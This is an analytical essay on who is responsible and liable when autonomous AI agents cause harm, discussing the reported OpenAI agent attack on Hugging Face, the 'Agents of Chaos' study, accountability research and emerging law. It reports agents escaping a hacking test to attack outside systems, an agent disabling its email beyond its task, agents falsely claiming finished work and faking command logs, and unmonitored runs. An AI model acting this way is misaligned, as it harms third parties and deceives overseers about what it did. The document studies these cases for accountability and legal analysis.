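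People can be to blame for a kind of harm they could foresee, even if they did not foresee the exact sequence of events. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have predicted that hundreds of agents would work together to get round a check that did not exist. But according to the company's own accounts, its staff had several warnings before the attack that agents in a hacking test could get onto the internet and break into someone else's computers.

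| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
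| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found that someone had taken control of an internal system | Staff shut the system down, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |

After these warnings, it was foreseeable that the agents might attack an outside company, because they had already reached the internet and broken into a system they were not meant to touch. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary it published the same day says they "should have". The summary's wording is a stronger admission because it implies that staff fell short of a standard, not just that they missed an opportunity.

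California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number supports the claim of foreseeability only if many of those incidents happened before the attack.

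*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since. This response may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but it does not help show that the attack was unforeseeable, because OpenAI could have planned for a problem that every lab has identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

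Some evidence supports OpenAI. One of the outside investigators wrote an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If the attack surprised someone who studies such behaviour professionally, we should be careful about calling it obvious in hindsight. But the investigator may have thought some sort of escape was likely and been surprised only by the scale of the attack.

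### Whether anyone could have stopped it

In the warehouse case, the maker and the firm could each blame the other. Here OpenAI developed, deployed and tested the models, and it owned the systems that were supposed to contain them. Other people also contributed. ExploitGym's designers had unintentionally included impossible tasks, some Hugging Face users had left their login details exposed online, and other companies' software had flaws, but only OpenAI could decide whether the agents ran.

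OpenAI is responsible under the preventability test, however careful it was, because it could have cancelled the tests. Looking at what it could reasonably have done is more useful. It could have stopped the run on 27 June, or waited after 5 July until it understood what the agents had been doing. It could also have used its monitors, which are programs that read an agent's written reasoning and look for misbehaviour. They were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

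OpenAI had a reason to turn off other safeguards, since tests can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack. It later found that its usual ChatGPT setup could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them during these tests. But the need to measure a model's full abilities does not explain why nobody was watching the agents, because a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff need not make the agent less capable.

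OpenAI had no practical control over the attack while it was happening because it did not know about it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. A supervisor who took a week to notice that a robot had hurt someone could hardly plead lack of control if they had chosen not to watch it.

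Particular people at OpenAI are harder to blame. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff made the decision on 27 June, and different leaders handled the incident on 5 July. Each group may have known too little to see the whole danger. Royakkers and colleagues would ask whether anyone had a duty to pass on what they knew, as the chair of their editorial board did. If nobody had that duty, the failure lies in how the company organised its work. List's view that an organisation can be responsible over and above its members fits this case better than it fits the careful version of the warehouse accident, because OpenAI had several chances to act.

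Each of the 700 agents could have refused to join, as some others did, but one refusal would probably not have stopped the attack. Almost none of them would therefore be responsible under the preventability test, but all of them would count as contributors under Glavaničová and Pascucci's conditions if a norm forbade the attack. One agent did much of the organising, and METR estimates that it gave out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Even if we call that agent a ringleader, blaming it would not give Hugging Face compensation or a meaningful apology.

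The case supports the risk-taking argument more than Matthias's. OpenAI could not predict what its agents would do, but it knew that they were unpredictable and had seen them escape. How much its staff knew remains uncertain. METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's safeguards or response, so much of the public evidence about the staff comes from OpenAI, which California is suing.

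### The agent that disabled its own email

In the Hugging Face case, one company controlled nearly everything. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which control was divided. The six AI agents in the study had their own email accounts and file storage, had access to a chat service, and could run commands on their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them misbehave.

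Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. A provider, such as the AI company Anthropic, supplied the agent's language model. People with no authority over the agent, whom the paper calls non-owners, could also send it messages.

In "Disproportionate Response", the first of the paper's eleven main case studies, an agent became involved in a conflict over keeping some information confidential. It had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program instead. Disabling the program does not itself delete an email, and the agent did not properly check whether the sensitive information was gone.

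Shapira and colleagues leave open who should answer for harms like this. They use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, so they do not consider the agent itself responsible. Each person or institution involved has an excuse. Someone who asks an agent to keep a secret may have no idea that it cannot delete an email. The owner may not have asked for anything. The provider trained the model but did not choose its tools or permissions. Whoever deployed the agent with such wide powers can say that it misused them in a way nobody requested.

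These excuses are not equally good. The agents had no restrictions on which tools they could use and could even rewrite their own operating instructions. According to Shapira and colleagues, they could carry out simple tasks but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. A person who gives such an agent broad powers can foresee that it will sometimes use them badly, even without foreseeing what it will do to its email. In an ordinary home or office, I would therefore look first at whoever granted the powers, and at the requester only if they knew or should have known what the agent might do. In the experiment, though, everyone had agreed to let researchers try to break the agents, so they had accepted the risk of such damage.

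The researchers in the study were looking for failures. One example is enough to show that a failure is possible, but the study was not designed to measure how often agents fail. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. An investigator who relied on an agent's own account would sometimes blame the wrong person.

### Records that no one can quietly change

The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, agents had deliberately made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. These false entries were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable, and some of the agents' messages were missing. OpenAI also did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini points out, so outsiders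 could not judge whether a badly worded prompt had contributed.

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system for keeping better records and using them to assign responsibility. Each message between agents carries a digital signature that identifies its author. The author must also list the earlier messages it is acting on and state the message's intended effect. The system seals the messages in batches, so changing or deleting one later leaves a trace.

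After something goes wrong, Audita works backwards:

1. The operator states the bad outcome precisely, for example that a robot came too close to a person.
2. The system collects the messages that led to the outcome and discards any whose intended effect never reached it. This step would clear Billy, whose rock never hit an intact bottle.
3. It grades the remaining messages, and any required messages that nobody sent, by whether changing them would have prevented the outcome.
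4. It reruns the events with each proposed cause removed, and reports that cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set amount.

The grade in the third step is a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility:

grade = 1 / (number of messages changed + number of others held fixed)

Suppose two planning programs each order a robot into an aisle, and either order alone would have caused an accident. We would have to cancel both orders to prevent the accident, so each program gets a grade of 1/2. If a supervisor could have prevented it by sending a stop command, the missing command gets a grade of 1.

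Audita then reports separately what duties each party had, whether the party broke them, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. It finds a party culpable only if the party broke a duty and the breach helped cause the harm. In the warehouse case with the broken stop button, it would report that the supervisor broke a duty but was not culpable.

In tests on teams of language models solving school maths problems, Audita's errors in assigning responsibility were about a third as large as those of a standard method in which a language model reads the log and names a culprit. Du and Chen also built test cases from public records of robot accidents. Audita correctly identified the responsibility they had built into these cases, and forged records did not change its verdicts. When the harm was a genuine accident, Audita assigned no blame, whereas the language models always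 named a culprit. That last result matters most here, because a system that always finds a culprit would produce scapegoats. But Du and Chen designed the test cases themselves, so success on them does not show that a court would accept the verdicts.

Audita would have been hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. It assumes that agents influence one another only through the channel it records, but OpenAI's agents had built their own. It can check a cause exactly only if it can rerun the events exactly. Otherwise, it relies on statistics from repeated runs. Finding causes can also take impractically long when there are many messages, and these agents sent tens of thousands.

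Audita can also detect breaches only of registered duties. Du and Chen prove that it never finds a breach by a party that follows the rules. This protects innocent parties, but also companies that register few duties for themselves. If OpenAI had registered no duty to stop a test after an alert, Audita would have found no breach in the decision on 27 June. The warehouse robot's maker could similarly escape blame, because its decision to skip a test was not a message to any robot and came long before the accident.

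### A theorem about the limits of accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that better records will not always help. They consider groups of people and machines that act together, such as doctors working with software that reallocates ventilators against their instructions. They ask whether any method of assigning responsibility to individual members of such a group could satisfy four axioms:

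- **Attributability:** a member is responsible for an outcome only if it helped cause it.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** a member's responsibility cannot exceed its ability to predict the outcome.
- **Non-Vacuity:** for every type of outcome, at least one member has more than trivial responsibility.
- **Completeness:** for every type of outcome, the members' responsibility adds up to the whole.

No method of assigning responsibility can satisfy all four axioms if the machines' autonomy exceeds a certain limit and the group contains a feedback loop, in which at least one person and one machine influence each other. The proof assumes a particular model of how the machines choose their actions. Below the limit, methods that satisfy all four axioms can be constructed.

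A hypothetical example shows why the axioms conflict. Suppose a doctor could predict a death well enough to bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, and the software well enough to bear at most 0.4. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, but the Foreseeability Bound limits their total to 0.7. Keeping better records after the death would not change what either could have predicted before it.

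The limit is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest such loop. For one doctor and one program, it is 0.5. Tibebu and Shemtaga compare this limit with the product of two measures of a machine's autonomy, each between 0 and 1. The first measures how independent the machine's beliefs are of its supervisor's, and the second measures how often it does things the supervisor wouldn't approve. If a program scores 0.8 on the first and 0.7 on the second, the product is 0.56, which is over the limit.

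A loop has at least two members, so the limit is at least 0.5, and the product can exceed it only if both measures are above 0.5. The theorem therefore applies only to machines that act outside their supervisors' approval more than half the time. Few people would knowingly keep using a hospital program that did this. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 groups, and the results agreed with the theorem, but simulations cannot show how many real groups are over the limit.

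A legal system also probably does not need all four axioms. Vicarious liability can conflict with Attributability, and strict liability can conflict with the Foreseeability Bound. Under the law, some harms, such as storm damage, are nobody's responsibility, which conflicts with Non-Vacuity if that axiom covers every type of outcome.

Completeness is the hardest to defend. Tibebu and Shemtaga trace it partly to a principle of Roman law that every actionable harm has someone to sue. But a harm is "actionable" only if the law allows someone to sue over it, so the principle does not imply that every harm has a responsible party. They also appeal to the kind of causal test used in tort law and by Braham and van Hees. Du and Chen show that Audita's results match that test's in all their scenarios, yet Audita's grades do not have to add up to 1. Courts do not always divide responsibility into shares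 either. Under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga mention as a possible model for highly autonomous groups, each of several defendants can owe the victim the full amount.

The axioms are more plausible as a theory of blame, at least without Completeness, which anyone who believes in blameless accidents would reject.

The theorem may not cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents acted far outside what their supervisors would have approved, but the supervisors did not know what the agents were doing, so it is hard to find a loop in which people and agents influenced each other. Even if there was one, we would have to decide how broadly to describe the outcome before we could apply the Foreseeability Bound.

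## How current law assigns liability

A court must decide who pays for a worker's broken leg even when it cannot decide who is to blame. If it finds nobody liable, the worker bears the loss. We can describe any liability rule by who pays, what triggers the duty to pay, what the victim must prove and which defences are available.

Negligence, the general rule in English-speaking countries, makes people pay for harm they cause by being careless. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), in effect since 1 January 2026, removes one defence to such claims. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It applies to products that first go on sale or into use from 9 December 2026.

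| | Negligence | AB 316 | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | Anyone who failed to take reasonable care | Whoever is liable under other rules | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer, a distributor or a firm that substantially modified the product |
| Trigger | Careless conduct that causes harm | No new trigger | A defect that causes injury, damage to private property or loss of private data |
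| What the victim must prove | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and harm | The same as before | A defect, damage and a causal link, with help from presumptions |
| Main defences left | Reasonable care, unforeseeable harm, the victim's own fault | All the usual ones, but not that the AI acted autonomously | The defect arose later (with exceptions), nobody could have discovered it, the law required it, or the victim was at fault |

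### When reasonable care is not enough

Negligence law comes closest to the view that people are responsible for the risks they take. If the risk was justified, the victim bears the loss. This may satisfy a philosopher, since no one deserves blame, but it leaves the victim to pay the medical bills.

The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm other people. In our warehouse example, with a tested robot and a watchful supervisor, the chance of injury was still 0.002 each time a robot met a crouching worker. Over 10,000 such meetings, we should expect 20 injuries even if nobody is careless. Many countries have insurance schemes that pay injured workers without proof of fault, but a customer or passer-by hurt by a similar robot could not usually rely on them.

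Under strict liability, the maker or the firm would pay for all 20 injuries, even if it had been careful. It would therefore have to compare the cost of the injuries with what the robots save, and might decide not to use them. Under negligence law, it has less reason to make that comparison.

Strict liability for robots alone could also make people less safe. Suppose forklift trucks with careful human drivers would injure 30 people doing the same work. If firms had to pay for every injury caused by a robot but only for injuries caused by a human driver's carelessness, some would go back to the forklifts.

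Negligence can also be hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that victims cannot prove it because the evidence about design, training and safety decisions is inside the developers' labs, where victims cannot see it. It adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. The group proposes strict liability for developers of the most powerful systems, but only for catastrophic harm, so the proposal would not cover lesser injuries such as a worker's broken leg.

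### A defect that appears after delivery

The European Union's directive resembles Glavaničová and Pascucci's proposal for machines with design defects. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold.

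In the version of the warehouse accident where the manufacturer was careful, the robot learned to push low objects aside after it left the factory. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. But it loses this defence if the defect is due to software within its control, and it has control if it can supply updates. A manufacturer that could update its robots would therefore probably have to pay, even if it had taken every precaution. If it could not update them, the injured worker might have to argue that letting a robot learn without limits around people was a defect from the start.

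In the original accident, the maker could also owe the worker full compensation even though the supervisor failed to press the button, because its liability does not shrink when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. It may be able to recover some of the money from the firm under national law. This outcome is the opposite of Elish's crumple zone, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame.

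To get compensation, the claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Once a claim looks plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

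The duty to disclose would not help much with the skipped test, because the maker cannot hand over results it never had. But a robot that drives into a person has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, so the worker might not need test results. A medical program's choice of a slightly worse treatment would be harder to call an obvious malfunction.

A maker also gains little by remaining ignorant. It can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, but this depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what the maker knew.

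Victims may be able to use evidence about other machines of the same model to show that a machine was defective. In a 2015 case described by the legal publisher Mondaq, the EU's highest court held that pacemakers from a group that failed unusually often could count as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. That reasoning would suit robots that all leave the factory with the same fault, but would be less useful if each robot has learned something different since delivery.

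The directive leaves several kinds of loss with the victim:

- Companies cannot claim for their own losses, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI.
- Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.
- A firm that merely uses a robot is not on the list of liable parties.
- A machine that is as safe as people are entitled to expect is not defective, even if it occasionally hurts someone. Many of the 20 injuries could fall into this category.

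The member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. They generally cannot offer more or less protection than it provides, but they may, within limits, make manufacturers pay even for defects that nobody could have discovered. The outcome of a case about a learning robot may therefore depend on the country. Products that went on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old directive of 1985, so robots already working in warehouses will not come under the new rules unless someone substantially modifies them. The original wording left products first sold on that date under neither directive, but a correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

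In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the member states and the European Parliament to agree on it. A worker who wants to sue the firm for poor supervision, rather than the maker for a defect, still has to rely on national rules of proof.

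### The defence California removed

California's statute bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant winning with this argument. Legislators wanted to rule it out before any defendant won with it. According to the analysis, the bill preserves the principle that "humans are responsible for the harms they cause", however autonomous their tools are.

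The law firm Baker Botts calls the statute's prohibition narrow. Defendants can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation, about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, or about the fault of some other "person or entity". The statute does not create a new right to sue or make anyone liable who took reasonable care, so it does not make some human responsible for every harm.

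The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might keep out all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence the bill allows. They also leave room for another form of Matthias's argument. The robot's maker cannot tell a California court that the robot acted on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable maker would have foreseen that the robot would learn to push people aside, and it can support this with the same evidence about the robot's learning.

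A robot's maker might argue that the robot's autonomy is itself an excuse, or that a careful maker could not have known the robot would cause the harm. These arguments differ in principle, but courts may find it hard in practice to stop a defendant from presenting the first as the second. One safeguard would be to ask only whether the maker could have foreseen that kind of harm.

The maker and the firm can also still blame each other or the supervisor. But a court would probably reject a defendant's argument that the AI itself is an "entity" at fault, since accepting it would restore the defence that the statute removes.

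### An airline and a search engine

The California Senate Rules Committee cites a Canadian case as an example of the defence that AB 316 rules out. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, a customer travelling to a grandmother's funeral, that customers could book a full-fare flight and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. But the airline required customers to apply before the flight, and it refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

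In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. It reasoned that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) sees the Air Canada case as a potential precedent for a duty of care over the chatbots that companies use. It is a weak precedent, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the decision does not settle what should happen when a thoroughly tested chatbot still makes a mistake.

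On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court found the system had confused the publishers with other companies. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not use the protections that EU law gives to hosts and search engines.

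The trade publication PPC Land lists the court's three main reasons:

1. The summaries use their own words.
2. They contained claims that did not appear in any of the sources.
3. If the law treated them as search results, people harmed by false statements from a machine would have no legal remedy.

The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the results themselves, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports. Google planned to appeal and says its summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web.

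The court granted an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding that they were careless, so the publishers did not need to show how the mistake happened. But an injunction does not compensate them for customers they have already lost. They would have to claim damages separately, and fault would normally matter in that claim.

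The court treated the summaries as Google's own words. Glavaničová and Pascucci reject this approach for employees because it leaves out the person who acted. This is less of a problem with software, since there is no employee to leave out. The third reason is more open to challenge because it shows that victims need a remedy, but not that Google in particular should provide it. The court was closing a gap by choosing who should be liable, much as a legislature might.

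Both rulings concern what a company's system told the public on the company's own website. They help less when an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, because the agent is not speaking for the company. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, as it does with human staff. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, which a machine with no legal duties may be unable to do.

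American courts have begun to consider product liability claims against AI developers. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which the court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. The ruling did not establish that the developer was liable.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than write new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules.

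On 9 October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. This came after Anthropic admitted that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify what would happen to companies that disobeyed.

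Eastland also reports doubts about whether existing law is strong enough. Few precedents establish who must pay for damage caused by rogue agents or how careful a developer has to be, and an agent's behaviour depends on both its developer and its user. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

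Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more optimistic about existing law at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He suggested using state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, and said that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, which suggests that ordinary negligence claims may not always be enough. California's suit against OpenAI may show how far existing law reaches.

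Relying on existing law is also hard to reconcile with some plans to limit it. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. That may be fair if a criminal tricks a well-designed agent into stealing. But if a user gives a harmless instruction and the agent chooses a harmful way to carry it out, nobody has misused the agent, and the law still needs a rule for deciding whether the user or the developer is responsible.

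*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes another draft, which would override state AI laws for three years. Most American tort law is state law, so a broad version could remove some of the rules that the White House wants victims to use.

### A crime without a criminal mind

Criminal law is harder to apply than negligence law because it usually requires a guilty mind. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. The agents that recognised they were going too far in the Hugging Face attack might satisfy Ramírez Abarca's formulas for acting knowingly and intentionally, but a court cannot convict them because they are not legal persons. OpenAI's staff can be prosecuted, but there is no evidence that any of them intended the attack.

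Combining the two would not solve the problem under existing law. American courts can convict a company based on what an employee did and intended, but an AI agent is not an employee. This situation resembles Sparrow's war crime without a criminal and Danaher's retribution gap.

One solution is to require only a less guilty state of mind, such as recklessness or negligence, in the people who built or used the agent. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed this in their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's separate tests for operators and developers. The table compares the bill with three civil proposals, none of which is yet law. Representative Lori Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act in October 2026. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems,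 according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft Trump America AI Act.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | What the accuser would have to show | Possible defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Those who run an agent | They knew it would "recklessly" cause damage by hacking | They did not know |
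| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Those who build an agent | They knew or should have known that it could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Reasonable safeguards, or no reason to know |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Their agent caused harm | Reasonable care would not be a defence |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | For example, a defective design or a failure to warn | A deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and can pay |
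| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | They breached a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm | Reasonable care, or unforeseeable harm |

The test for operators would be awkward to apply if it requires the agent itself to be reckless, because a court would have to determine a program's state of mind. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan more simply, as liability for "reckless deployment", which would be easier to apply because a court could look for recklessness in a person.

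The test for developers would probably have covered OpenAI, which knew that its models could hack because it was testing that ability. The dispute would then be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. But the test also allows criminal charges against developers who merely should have known, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Danaher's account of retributive blame requires at least gross negligence, so it implies that some of these executives would not deserve punishment. Fines for the company would be easier to justify than prison for people who made an ordinary mistake.

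A developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable under this bill, even if its agent attacked a hospital. The CLAIM Act would make the developer pay even then. It comes closest to the view that a rule can assign responsibility without blame. But a firm that deployed the agent could still avoid liability if it had done nothing wrong and the developer had gone bankrupt.

### Agents without an owner

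All these rules work only if there is a person or company to sue or prosecute. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held responsible for them. The proposal borrows its categories from medieval English law on animals.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
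| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses bad legal advice | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Owners are liable for harm done by their agents, whether the agents are low-risk ("Pomeranians") or dangerous ("pit bulls"), and the dangerous ones also need closer regulation. Ownerless agents that do little harm ("foxes") are mostly a tolerable nuisance, though someone who deliberately releases a malicious model could still be liable. Liability is hardest to assign for dangerous agents with no owner ("wolves"). Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as an early example of a wolf, but it looks more like an escaped pit bull, because OpenAI owned the agents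 and ran the computers they started from.

If an autonomous agent that nobody owned or controlled caused damage, victims might have nobody to sue. The European Union's product liability directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people injured by defective products when nobody is liable or the liable parties cannot pay, preferably without using public money. A levy on companies that sell AI systems could fund such a scheme. Careful companies would then help pay for harm done by machines they did not build, which is easier to justify as insurance than as responsibility for the harm.
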